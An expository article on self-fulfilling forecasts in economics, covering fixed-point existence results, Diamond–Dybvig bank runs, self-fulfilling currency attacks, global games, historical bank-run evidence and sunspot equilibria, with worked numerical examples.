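# Equilibrium multiplicity, sunspots and learnability in self-referential expectations models

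## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In economics, a model of expectations is self-referential when the outcome people are trying to forecast depends on their forecasts. Prices, inflation, bank withdrawals and election results all depend on forecasts to some degree, unlike the weather, because people act on what they expect and their combined actions affect the outcome. The same facts, preferences and rules may therefore be compatible with several outcomes, each of which comes about if people expect it. Economists call such a self-consistent outcome an equilibrium, and speak of multiplicity when there is more than one. A sunspot is a random signal that has no effect on resources, preferences or technology but still moves outcomes because people expect it to. An equilibrium is learnable if people who start with roughly correct beliefs, and revise them as they see their errors, would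 end up there.

The puzzle is older than the models. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument that any forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so make itself wrong. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes the description of it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the definition true.

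### The theorem of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied to the pessimists by distinguishing private from public predictions. Private predictions are unpublished and have no influence on events, while public predictions can alter them. They studied the conditions under which a public prediction of a commodity's price will still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied this question for election polls, where a published lead may draw voters to the front-runner (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate behind (an underdog effect).

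Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, and let p be the published forecast. The response function R gives the outcome, R(p), after people react to the forecast. A forecast is self-confirming if R(p) = p, meaning that p is a fixed point of R.

If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then at least one forecast p satisfies R(p) = p. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, since no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, since no outcome lies above 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1, by the intermediate value theorem. For several forecasts at once, such as a list of prices, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

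The result holds even if the forecaster cannot find the point by trial and correction, though readers have often assumed otherwise. The philosopher Roger Buck worried about an infinite regress, in which the public reacts to each corrected forecast and falsifies it again, and he supposed that the theorem holds when the corrections converge. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) corrected him. Traffic provides an example where the corrections do not converge. Let p be the forecast share of drivers on a road, and suppose drivers avoid the crowd, so that the actual share is R(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 30% puts 70% on the road, a corrected forecast of 70% puts 30% there, and the corrections alternate forever. A forecast of 50% needs no correction, because it puts 50% on the road.

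### A bank with three correct forecasts

Continuity guarantees at least one self-confirming forecast, but it does not determine how many there are, which one will occur, or whether that one is good. A bank whose depositors watch each other illustrates this.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses the name "trackers" for people who act as they expect most others to act, each with a personal tipping point. Let every depositor be a tracker who withdraws once the expected share of withdrawals, p, exceeds that depositor's own threshold. R(p) is then the share of depositors whose thresholds lie below p. If the thresholds bunch around one half and thin out toward the extremes (with density 6t(1 − t) at threshold t), adding them up from 0 to p gives

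R(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast of 40% leads 35.2% to withdraw, and a forecast of 60% leads 64.8% to withdraw, so both are wrong. A forecast p is correct when 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. The fixed points are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1.

The slope of R, which measures how much the outcome changes when the forecast changes slightly, is 6p(1 − p). It is 0 at p = 0, 1.5 at p = 1/2, and 0 again at p = 1. Depositors overreact near p = 1/2, so raising the forecast from 50% to 51% raises withdrawals from 50% to about 51.5%. Multiple correct forecasts are possible only if depositors overreact at some p, because if the slope of R were below 1 everywhere, R(p) − p would fall steadily as p rose and could equal zero only once. The drivers above are an extreme case, with a slope of −1 throughout and a single correct forecast.

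If the forecaster announces p = 0, nobody withdraws and the bank carries on, but if the forecaster announces p = 1, everybody withdraws. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to which one to announce. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events can always be found efficiently, however predictions influence the data, and that they are often undesirable.

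The forecaster also has to know R, which is harder than it looks because, as Palacio-Vera points out, R depends on how far people believe the forecast. Each degree of belief therefore has its own set of correct forecasts. In the bank example, suppose that a share c of depositors believe the published figure, while the rest expect no withdrawals and stay put whatever they read. The response becomes c times R(p), and its steepest slope is 1.5c. If c is below two thirds, the slope stays under 1 and only p = 0 is self-confirming. This slope condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary, since no other fixed point appears until c reaches 8/9. The bank therefore has one correct forecast when 85% of depositors believe the published figure and three when all of them do.

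*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster whose forecast is used by a decision-maker to set policy. A forecaster who wants to minimize squared error and knows exactly how the decision-maker will react corrects fully for that reaction and stays unbiased. When the reaction is uncertain, the forecaster has to trade bias against variance, and the best forecast is generally biased.

### Objections to the theorem

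Most critics have objected to the assumption of continuity. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon's use of continuous variables was illegitimate, and doubted that pure mathematics could establish any fact about society. John Barrow repeated the first objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. The economist Steven Durlauf had already replied, in a review of one of Barrow's books, that this objection missed the point.

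Barrow is right about the mathematics, but the resulting error is small where the public reacts gradually. With 101 drivers and the crowd-avoiding rule, no whole-number forecast confirms itself, but a forecast of 50 drivers produces 51 and a forecast of 51 produces 50, so the error is only one driver. The bank example avoids even this error because a higher forecast never lowers the outcome. Under that condition, a self-confirming forecast exists whether or not R is continuous, by a different fixed-point theorem due to Alfred Tarski. As the forecast rises, the outcome can jump from below it to above it, but cannot fall back below without equalling it at some point.

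If people's reactions to a forecast include a large downward jump, every possible forecast can be badly wrong. This happens, for example, if all drivers take a road when the forecast share of drivers using it is under one half, and all avoid it otherwise. How common such reactions are is an empirical question, and on this the critics have a better case. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, stress that the 1954 papers showed only that correct public prediction was possible. They cite Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, for the view that smooth reaction functions conflict with what we know of social behaviour, so the theorem rarely applies.

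Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, raised a more technical objection from within economic theory. Under uncertainty, a market prediction can at best be statistically correct, and Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies such a prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The difficulty arises when the data themselves carry information, as prices do. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and some traders know which one holds while others only watch the price. If the price differs between the states, the watchers can infer the state, and their trades may then make the price the same in both. But when the price is the same, the watchers learn nothing, and their uninformed trades drive the two prices apart again, so neither situation can last. This happens because information changes discontinuously, with any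 price difference, however small, fully revealing the state. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) also presents a simple counterexample to existence, but it reviews results showing that for some classes of economy an equilibrium exists generically, that is, outside exceptional cases.

### From one forecast to a path

Most economic forecasts concern a sequence of outcomes subject to chance disturbances. No such forecast can be right every time, so the natural standard is to be right on average. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) turned this standard into a hypothesis about people. He proposed that their expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory", and he called such expectations rational. He meant that people's expectations scatter around the theory's prediction, not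 that business owners solve equations, predict perfectly or all expect the same thing.

Muth's first model was a market for a crop that farmers must plant one period before they sell it. Let x be the price, measured as a deviation from its normal level. If farmers expect a higher price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price, so the actual price slopes downward in the expected price. As with the drivers, a negative slope leaves one self-confirming forecast, the normal price. Muth inferred that a public prediction would have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information, since people would already expect what the theory predicts. That inference holds only if the theory makes a single prediction. In the bank example it makes three, and an announcement might well determine which one comes true.

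The timing changes when buyers can store the crop. Speculators buy today if they expect a higher price tomorrow, and their buying raises today's price. The simplest equation with this feature is

x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)] + u(t).

Here x(t) is today's outcome, E[x(t+1)] is the average value of tomorrow's outcome given what people know today, b is how strongly expectations affect outcomes, and u(t) is a shock, assumed for simplicity to average zero and be independent across periods. For a company share, x would be the price and b would be close to the discount factor β, the present value of one unit of money received next period. A rational expectations equilibrium is a path of x on which people's forecasts are correct on average given what they know. The unknown is now a rule for turning news into forecasts, rather than a number as it was in 1954.

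One such rule is to expect zero always. Then x(t) = u(t), tomorrow's outcome does average zero, and the rule confirms itself. It is not the only one. Suppose that when a shock arrives people raise their forecast for tomorrow by k times the shock. With b = 2 and k = 1, the path

x(t) = 3u(t) + u(t−1) + ½u(t−2) + ¼u(t−3) + …

also satisfies the equation. Today's average of tomorrow's outcome is u(t) + ½u(t−1) + ¼u(t−2) and so on, and doubling it and adding u(t) gives the path back. Any other k would work as well, each with its own path.

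Thistle (2018), in *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations*, traces the multiplicity of linear models to this coefficient, the immediate response of forecasts to a shock, which John Taylor had found to be free in a 1977 example. Requiring forecasts to be correct on average does not determine it. The usual remedy is to discard every path that explodes. With b = ½ this works, since any k other than zero makes the effect of an old shock double each period, and only x(t) = u(t) remains. With b = 2 the effects die away, so no path is discarded. Thistle considers the remedy arbitrary because stability is unrelated to the cause of the problem, and proposes choosing the path with the smallest squared forecast error instead. Either criterion is an additional assumption, and the two can select different paths. In the equation above, minimizing the squared forecast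 error gives k = −1/b, which makes tomorrow's outcome perfectly foreseeable, rather than the k = 0 of x(t) = u(t).

None of these equilibria describes what people believe. If every depositor trusts a forecast of 40% withdrawals, they all believe 40%, and they are wrong. Conversely, p = 1 is an equilibrium even when nobody has thought of a run. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, grants that people have every reason to forecast correctly but does not conclude that they will, because a correct forecast has to allow for the possibly mistaken forecasts of everyone else. Rational expectations are in this sense a Nash equilibrium of beliefs, in which each person's forecast is right provided the others hold theirs. A depositor who knew R perfectly would still not know whether to expect 0 or 1. Stephen DeCanio complained in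 *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) that the literature was "strangely vague" about how people could arrive at such expectations. Economists later developed theories of learning to fill this gap.

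## Bank runs and currency attacks as self-fulfilling outcomes

The bank example assumes the tipping points at which depositors withdraw. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave a reason for such tipping points in 1983. Their bank promises cash on demand but holds assets that are worth much less now than later, so each depositor has to worry about what the others will do. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) reworks the model with numbers that a reader can check by hand.

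### A bank that works unless people expect it to fail

One hundred people each have 1 to invest. The only asset is worth 1 if sold early and 2 if held until later. A quarter of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. Anyone who holds the asset directly therefore gets 1 if they turn out to need the money early and 2 if they don't.

A bank can narrow this gap. It collects the 100, buys the asset, and offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 needy depositors withdraw early, the bank sells 32 units of the asset to pay them. The remaining 68 double to 136, or about 1.81 for each of the other 75 depositors. The average payout is lower than without the bank (1.68 rather than 1.75), but cautious people prefer the deposit because it pays more when they need money most. If consuming an amount c is worth 1 − 1/c to them,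 as Diamond assumes, the deposit raises their expected utility from 0.375 to 0.391.

The bank cannot verify who is needy, so it has to pay anyone who asks. A patient depositor therefore compares 1.28 now with whatever will be left later. If a share p of depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait will receive

2(1 − 1.28p)/(1 − p).

The payoff from waiting is 1.81 when the share of depositors withdrawing, p, is 25%, so waiting is best if only the needy withdraw. The payoff falls as p rises and reaches 1.28, the amount promised to those who withdraw early, when p is 56.25%. Above that share, a patient depositor does better by withdrawing too. Once 79 people withdraw, nothing is left for those who wait, because paying all 79 would take 101.12 and the bank has only 100.

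The response function R(p) is therefore a step function, equal to 25% for any forecast p below 56.25% and 100% for any forecast above it. The forecasts of 25% and 100% are both self-fulfilling. At exactly 56.25%, patient depositors are indifferent, and there is a third equilibrium in which just enough of them withdraw to make the forecast correct. This equilibrium is unstable, because the slightest change in the forecast leads either all or none of them to withdraw. The smooth curve 3p² − 2p³ describes depositors with many different thresholds, whereas here all the patient depositors have the same one.

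Both main outcomes survive small errors in depositors' forecasts. Expecting 27% of depositors to withdraw does not start a run, and expecting 97% to withdraw does not stop one. Diamond infers that a run on a trusted bank needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, since they might expect other readers to act on it. Passers-by who saw a queue in the street might also conclude that a run had begun, so a bank would once have wanted a large lobby.

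In a full run the bank sells everything early and depositors get 1 each on average, so as a group they would have done better without a bank. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that such a panic can be collectively irrational but rational for each person, who has a strong incentive to be among the first to withdraw. The fragility comes from the early payment d, which puts the tipping point at (2 − d)/d. With d = 1 no forecast can cause a run, but the bank then does nothing for depositors who need their money early. With d = 1.1 the tipping point is 82%, and with d = 1.28 it is 56%.

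### Suspension and deposit insurance

A bank can remove the bad equilibrium by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Those who wait will then get 1.81 however many people try to withdraw, so no patient depositor has a reason to join a queue and the bank never has to carry out the threat. In this example, any higher limit up to 56 would also work, because those who wait would still get at least 1.28.

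That slack matters if the number of depositors who need their money is uncertain. If that number varies enough, a bank that suspends payments will sometimes turn some of them away. Suspension also has to be credible. Diamond notes that banks usually had discretion over it, so depositors could not be sure it would come in time.

With deposit insurance, no one is turned away. The government promises 1.28 early and 1.81 late regardless of how many withdraw. If everyone withdrew early, the bank would owe 128 against assets of 100, and the government would have to raise the difference through taxes. Patient depositors who trust the promise have no reason to run, so with sound assets the government never pays. A private insurer would find this harder, since it would have to hold large liquid reserves for an event its own guarantee is meant to prevent. Loans from a central bank can also stop a run,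 but the central bank can choose not to make them. Diamond cites Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who blamed the severity of the Great Depression in the United States on the Federal Reserve's failure to lend.

Insurance, however, leads depositors and other lenders to stop caring what the bank does with their money. *The Economics of Currency Crises and Contagion* (Pesenti and Tille, 2000) describes how banks that expect a rescue borrow and invest too riskily, and how foreign lenders who expect one lend to them with little regard for the risk. A guarantee against panics can therefore make real losses more likely, unless regulators limit the risks that banks take.

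Losses in turn make panics easier to trigger. Suppose depositors learn that the asset will be worth only 1.5 later instead of 2, though it still sells for 1 today. The tipping point falls from 56% to 34%. If the later value drops below about 1.41, the tipping point is under 25%, so withdrawals by the needy alone exceed it and a run is the only equilibrium. Whether this bank fails therefore depends on beliefs only while the later value is above that level.

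### Pegged currencies

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it at a fixed rate and faces much the same problem as a bank. In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Obstfeld (1986) showed that even a peg that could last forever may collapse because people expect it to.

Obstfeld's later work is known for three zones, which a small game between two traders illustrates. Each trader has 6 units of the currency to sell for the central bank's foreign reserves. Selling has a small cost, so a trader profits only if the reserves run out and the currency falls. With reserves of 20, the peg is safe because the two traders together cannot exhaust them. With reserves of 6, the peg is doomed because either trader can break it alone. With reserves of 10, the peg falls if both sell and holds otherwise, so each trader wants to sell only if the other will. Chamley (2012)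 compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if they act together.

Reserves alone seldom determine whether a currency peg survives, because a government can usually defend its currency by raising interest rates if it is willing to accept the economic harm. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, described how high unemployment can bring on a crisis through this channel. If investors fear a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates. Higher rates slow the economy and make the peg harder to maintain, so the government may devalue, as investors feared.

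Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, presents Laurence Copeland's version of this argument, in which the zones follow from comparing the government's losses from keeping and abandoning the peg. Let g be the amount by which the government would like to devalue. If markets trust the peg, the loss from keeping it is g². If they expect a devaluation, high interest rates raise that loss to, say, (2g)². Let the loss of credibility from abandoning the peg be 4. The government then keeps the peg whatever markets expect if g is below 1, and abandons it whatever they expect if g is above 2. If g is between 1 and 2, the government keeps the peg when markets trust it and abandons it when they expect a devaluation.

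The crisis of September 1992 is the standard example. Britain was in a recession, with unemployment above 10%, while sterling's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism tied British interest rates to Germany's high ones. On the morning of 16 September the Bank of England raised its rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. Neither step stopped the selling, and sterling left the mechanism that evening. The crisis eventually cost the country £3.3 billion.

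The episode fits a self-fulfilling attack, since higher interest rates were especially hard for a government in recession to bear, but it also fits an ordinary collapse, since speculators attacked the countries with the weakest economies first. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), Krugman judged the evidence for self-fulfilling crises in the 1990s weaker than some researchers had claimed. He also thought it was generally very difficult to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. In *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (2000), Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo propose a theory in which fundamentals determine whether a crisis occurs, but beliefs still play a crucial part in how it unfolds.

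Pesenti and Tille point out that none of these models explains what makes expectations shift. A peg may be vulnerable for years before anyone attacks it.

### How a little private doubt can leave one equilibrium

In the middle zone, each trader is sure what the others know. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that removing this certainty can eliminate the multiplicity, in models now called global games. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the idea to currencies by assuming that each trader sees the strength of the economy with a small private error.

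In a simplified version of their model, the strength of a peg, s, is the share of speculators who must attack to break it. If s is below 0, the peg falls by itself, and if s is above 100%, it survives even if everyone attacks. Attacking costs 1 and brings in 4 if the peg falls, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least a quarter. When everyone knows s exactly, the peg can either fall or survive at any value of s between 0 and 100%.

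Now suppose each speculator observes s with an error of up to 5 percentage points in either direction. All errors in that range are equally likely, and speculators have no prior reason to favour one value of s over another. The argument starts with speculators whose best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

- Anyone whose signal is below 2.5% attacks, because the chance that the peg is falling by itself is at least a quarter.
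- Those attacks are enough to break any peg with s below about 6.8%. Speculators can work this out, so anyone with a signal below 9.3% attacks as well.
- These additional attacks break pegs up to about 13%, which makes it worthwhile to attack on any signal below 15.5%.

The steps get smaller but continue until the cutoff reaches 77.5%. The same reasoning works downward from the strongest pegs. Anyone with a signal above 102.5% refrains from attacking. This saves some slightly weaker pegs, so speculators with slightly lower signals also refrain, and so on down to the same 77.5%. Only one equilibrium is left, in which pegs with a strength below 75% fall and stronger ones survive.

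A speculator exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether the others' signals are mostly higher or mostly lower, and so regards every attacking share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The critical strength is 75% because a peg that strong then has a one-in-four chance of falling, which is just enough to cover the cost of an attack. If attacking cost 2 instead of 1, the critical strength would drop to 50%. Morris and Shin valued this kind of result because it lets economists work out whether, for example, a tax on currency trading would prevent attacks, which they can't do with a model that has several equilibria and no account of how beliefs shift.

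The size of the error hardly matters, because even a tiny one destroys common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. To be sure that a peg would not fall by itself, a speculator needs a signal more than 5 points above zero. To be sure that everyone else is sure, the speculator needs a signal more than 15 points above zero, and each further level requires another 10. However strong the peg is, there is therefore some level at which speculators can no longer be sure.

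Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner extended the method to bank runs in 2005. Banks are harder to analyse because the incentive to withdraw does not always grow with the size of the run. In Diamond's example it is greatest when about 78% withdraw. Beyond that point the bank cannot pay everyone in the queue, so the incentive weakens, though withdrawing is still better than waiting and getting nothing. Goldstein and Pauzner nevertheless showed that a run occurs if and only if the bank's prospects fall below a single threshold. Weak fundamentals trigger the runs in their model, but many are still panics, in the sense that the bank would have survived if its patient depositors had stayed.

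### Public information brings the other equilibria back

The uniqueness result depends on people relying mainly on private information. Everyone sees a public signal and knows that others see it too, so they can better predict what others will do, and coordination on either outcome becomes easier to sustain.

The balance can be stated exactly if the errors follow a normal distribution. Measure s as a fraction between 0 and 1, let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the private error and τ that of the public error. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the public signal, if

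σ/τ² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5.

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the ratio is 1.1 and there is one equilibrium. If the public signal becomes more precise, with τ = 0.1, the ratio rises to 10 and there can be several equilibria.

In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2006) added a financial market whose price serves as a public signal of what traders privately know. As private information improves, the price becomes more accurate too. If the price's error, τ, is always twice the private error, σ, the ratio σ/τ² equals 1/(4σ), which is 1.25 when σ is 0.2 but 5 when σ is 0.05. More precise private information now restores multiplicity, the reverse of what happens when the precision of public information is fixed. Angeletos and Werning also found that where the equilibrium remains unique, better private information makes it more sensitive to shocks unrelated to fundamentals.

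Global games therefore do not rule out multiple equilibria for currencies or large banks, whose share prices and bond yields anyone can watch. Morris and Shin used their model to recommend prominent public announcements that would restore common knowledge that a peg is sound, and they thought the $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more through its publicity than through the money. But common knowledge that a peg *could* survive is the condition under which two equilibria exist, so an announcement has to make people expect the good one, as the European Central Bank's did for euro-area government bonds in 2012.

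### Panic or weak fundamentals

Historical evidence is much richer for banks than for currencies, and recent work has mostly favoured fundamentals. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Failing Banks*, assembled balance sheets for most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, covering roughly 37,000 banks, of which more than 5,000 failed. Before failing, banks typically suffered growing losses and came to rely on expensive funding other than ordinary deposits. These signs were visible in published accounts and made failures highly predictable, including those that involved runs.

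Studies of bank failures leave out the runs that banks survived. For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner used language models to search old newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934, before deposit insurance could have discouraged them. Most of these runs did not end in failure. On average, a run raised a bank's chance of failing within the year by 38 percentage points, from a normal level of about 0.9%. When banks in the weakest tenth suffered a run, 59% failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did.

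The closest match to a pure Diamond–Dybvig panic is a run that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, with no link to the bank's condition or the economy. The researchers found 53 such runs on national banks. About 11% led to failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. These runs had no significant effect on the local economy, whereas runs on weak banks reduced a measure of city manufacturing by 5%. They conclude that small shocks are unlikely to make a sound banking system collapse through panic alone.

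Their case is strong for failures but weaker for runs. Strong banks did suffer runs, particularly after bad news about the economy or other banks, and a bank's own accounts predicted runs much less well than failures. Surviving banks also lost deposits and loans worth about 7% of their assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years. The 11% figure rests on only about six failures, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high.

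In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily suspended payments. Others borrowed from fellow banks or received new money from their owners. Suspension is the remedy in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and outside support works in a similar way by persuading depositors that waiting is safe. The survival of strong banks is therefore consistent either with a bad equilibrium that these measures usually prevented or with no bad equilibrium at all.

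In *Bank Failures* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner infer from creditors' low recoveries that most failed banks that experienced runs were probably insolvent anyway. Defenders of the panic view can reply that hurried sales during a run reduce recoveries, but such sales do not explain why examiners so often blamed bad assets or why the losses appeared in the accounts beforehand. The two views are also hard to separate because panics in Goldstein and Pauzner's model occur only at banks with poor prospects, so both views predict a correlation between runs and weak fundamentals. The survival of strong banks is more informative because it is evidence against the version of the panic theory in which any bank can fail at any time.

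The runs of March 2023 have the same mixed character. The banks most exposed to rising interest rates suffered most, according to several studies that Correia and colleagues review. Silicon Valley Bank, the best-known case, held long-dated bonds that had lost value as rates rose. In terms of Diamond's example, these losses had lowered the tipping point, and most of the bank's deposits were unprotected because they exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank had disclosed the losses months before the run, yet depositors left within days. Weak fundamentals largely explain why the bank was vulnerable, but not why the run came that week. Correia and colleagues allow that panic may affect the timing, because an insolvent bank can stay open for some time while its depositors are inattentive. A run may then determine when the bank fails and how much damage the failure does.

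## Sunspot equilibria: when an irrelevant signal moves the outcome

A bank run or a currency attack needs something that shifts many people's expectations at once. Around 1980, Karl Shell, David Cass and Costas Azariadis showed that a random event of no economic importance can do this. If all depositors believe that a run will follow a certain signal, the signal sets off a run, so each depositor is right to watch for it.

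In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) call a variable intrinsic if it affects an economy's fundamentals (its resources, preferences or technology) and extrinsic if it doesn't. Sunspots "matter" if extrinsic uncertainty, or uncertainty about an extrinsic variable, affects what somebody consumes. The name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain business cycles by spots on the sun. Real sunspots might change harvests, which would make them intrinsic, but Shell (2007) thinks in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that such effects are probably very small.

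Azariadis published a macroeconomic model of sunspot equilibria in 1981, motivated by speculative manias such as the Dutch tulip craze (Zauner, 2008, *Sunspot Equilibria under Learning*). People in the model work when young, sell what they make for money, and spend it when old. What the money will buy depends on the next generation, so workers have to guess what that generation will believe. Once prices respond to a signal, later generations have good reason to respond to it too. Azariadis found that such self-fulfilling beliefs influence up to half of the model's rational expectations equilibria.

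### When sunspots cannot matter

Cass and Shell proved that sunspots have no effect if people agree on the odds, dislike risk, and can all trade beforehand in a complete set of markets, including markets for bets on the sunspot itself. Suppose instead that one person consumes 14 units if sunspots appear and 6 if they do not, with equal odds, while another consumes 6 and 14. Sunspots do not change the total, so both could consume 10 in either case, which they would prefer because they dislike risk. When everyone can trade in complete markets, no equilibrium can be changed to make both people better off, so the allocation of 14 and 6 is not an equilibrium.

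If people disagree about the odds of sunspots, they will bet on them, so sunspots must matter. Cass and Shell focused more on the case where people agree about the odds but some cannot trade in time. In their model, an older generation can trade securities before anyone observes the sunspots, while a younger generation is born afterwards. The young cannot insure against being born into the wrong state, so sunspots can matter in equilibrium.

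Missing markets, an infinite horizon, imperfect competition and externalities can also allow sunspots to affect outcomes, though none of these guarantees it. So can a failure of convexity, the condition that people can divide and average goods and activities freely. In this case sunspots can be useful. For example, if each job takes a full day but everyone would prefer to work half a day, assigning the jobs by lottery may give everyone better prospects before the draw than any arrangement without chance. In the convex economies of Cass and Shell, by contrast, sunspots impose unnecessary risk.

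Whether a government should suppress sunspot equilibria depends on how it counts people not yet born. A planner who averages a person's welfare over the states in which they might be born will object to the needless risk. But Cass and Shell's sunspot equilibria are efficient if the planner treats the same person born in two different states as two people. The argument for doing so is that the good state was never available to someone born into the bad one.

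In *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, Woodford (1987) explains why nobody would profit by opening the missing market, even if sunspots moved prices a lot. The trades that would eliminate sunspots in Azariadis's model are trades by people not yet born, so no firm can earn anything by offering them. The same sunspot equilibria survive if everyone can trade freely after birth. Azariadis's own explanation was that there are too many possible sunspots to insure against. Woodford found this unsatisfactory because a financial firm would notice any signal prominent enough to coordinate a whole economy.

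### A coin toss between equilibria

In the simplest case, the sunspot only determines which of the equilibria that exist without it will occur. Suppose every depositor in the bank with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ reads the same weather report, and they all expect p = 1 if it predicts rain and p = 0 if it does not. Their expectations are correct in both cases, whatever the chance of rain, because R(1) = 1 and R(0) = 0.

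The chance of rain affects whether people use the bank. Shell points out that nobody would deposit money in a bank that was certain to suffer a run. In Diamond's numerical example, the deposit raises expected utility from 0.375 to 0.391 if there is no run. If a run leaves everyone with 1, which gives zero utility, the deposit is still worth making as long as the chance of a run is below about 4%. James Peck and Shell confirmed in 2003 that sunspots can trigger runs even when depositors foresee the possibility. The best deposit contract allows runs if the probability is small and rules them out if it is large.

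Sunspots can create new equilibria as well as randomize between existing ones. In Cass and Shell's model, if nobody can trade securities before the sunspot, or if only one person can and so has no one to trade with, sunspots can only randomize between existing equilibria. But Cass and Shell also constructed an economy with two early traders that has only one equilibrium without sunspots and at least one more with them. Bets between the two traders shift wealth between them according to the sunspot. This shift changes prices, which gives the traders a reason to bet. Counting the equilibria of a model without sunspots can therefore understate the range of possible outcomes.

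### Fluctuations around a single steady state

Sunspots can also cause fluctuations around one steady state, a value at which the economy would stay if nothing disturbed it. This happens when the steady state is indeterminate, meaning that many non-explosive equilibrium paths lie close to it. In *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria*, Evans and McGough (2015) give a version of the money economy that reduces, near its steady state, to

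x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)], with b = 1 − σ.

Here x is roughly the percentage by which the purchasing power of money differs from normal, and σ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. There is no shock u(t), so the fundamentals never change.

With σ = 3, b is −2, so money buys 2% less today if young workers expect it to buy 1% more next period. They can reach the same standard of living in old age with less work, and at σ = 3 they care little for a higher one, so they work less. Fewer goods are then on sale for the same amount of money, which lowers what money buys today. This raises the return on holding money until next period and reduces work further, until money buys 2% less.

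One equilibrium is x(t) = 0 for ever. To construct others, take any random δ(t) that nobody can forecast, meaning that its expected value one period ahead is always zero, and let

x(t) = x(t−1)/b + δ(t).

The expected value of x(t+1) is then x(t)/b, and b times that is x(t), as the equation requires. Conversely, in any equilibrium, people at t−1 expect x(t) to be x(t−1)/b, so any difference between the two is a surprise. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, use this to write every equilibrium of the model in the same form.

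Like the effects of old shocks in the earlier equation, these fluctuations stay bounded only if |b| is above 1. With b = −2, a surprise of 4 produces the sequence 4, −2, 1, −½, and so on, which shrinks toward zero. The theory does not determine how large the surprises are or what causes them. They could follow a coin toss, a horoscope or a commentator's mood, as long as everyone reacts in the same way.

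These fluctuations are related to the coin toss, but the toss is between paths and happens again every period. Without randomness, x could start at 4 and return to zero through −2 and 1, or start anywhere else and return the same way. Each surprise moves the economy from one such path to another. Farmer and Woodford (1997) built equilibria of this sort in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies and the Business Cycle* by randomizing over the many monetary paths of an overlapping-generations economy.

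### The resonant frequency condition

Much of the early literature used a simpler signal with only two states. Let x be +a in one state and −a in the other, and let π be the probability that the signal stays where it is for another period. In the +a state, the expected value of x next period is

πa − (1 − π)a = (2π − 1)a.

The equation then requires a = b(2π − 1)a. If a is not zero, it cancels, which leaves

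1/b = 2π − 1.

The −a state gives the same condition. With b = −2, π must be 1/4. When x is +a, people expect −½a on average next period, and multiplying that by −2 gives +a again. Because a cancels out of the condition, the swings can be any size. If |b| is less than 1, π would have to be below 0 or above 1, so no such signal exists.

The states need not be symmetric. In general, the two probabilities of staying must add up to 1 + 1/b. With b = −2, they could be 0 and ½. The economy then alternates between a high of +a that lasts one period and a low of −½a that lasts two periods on average.

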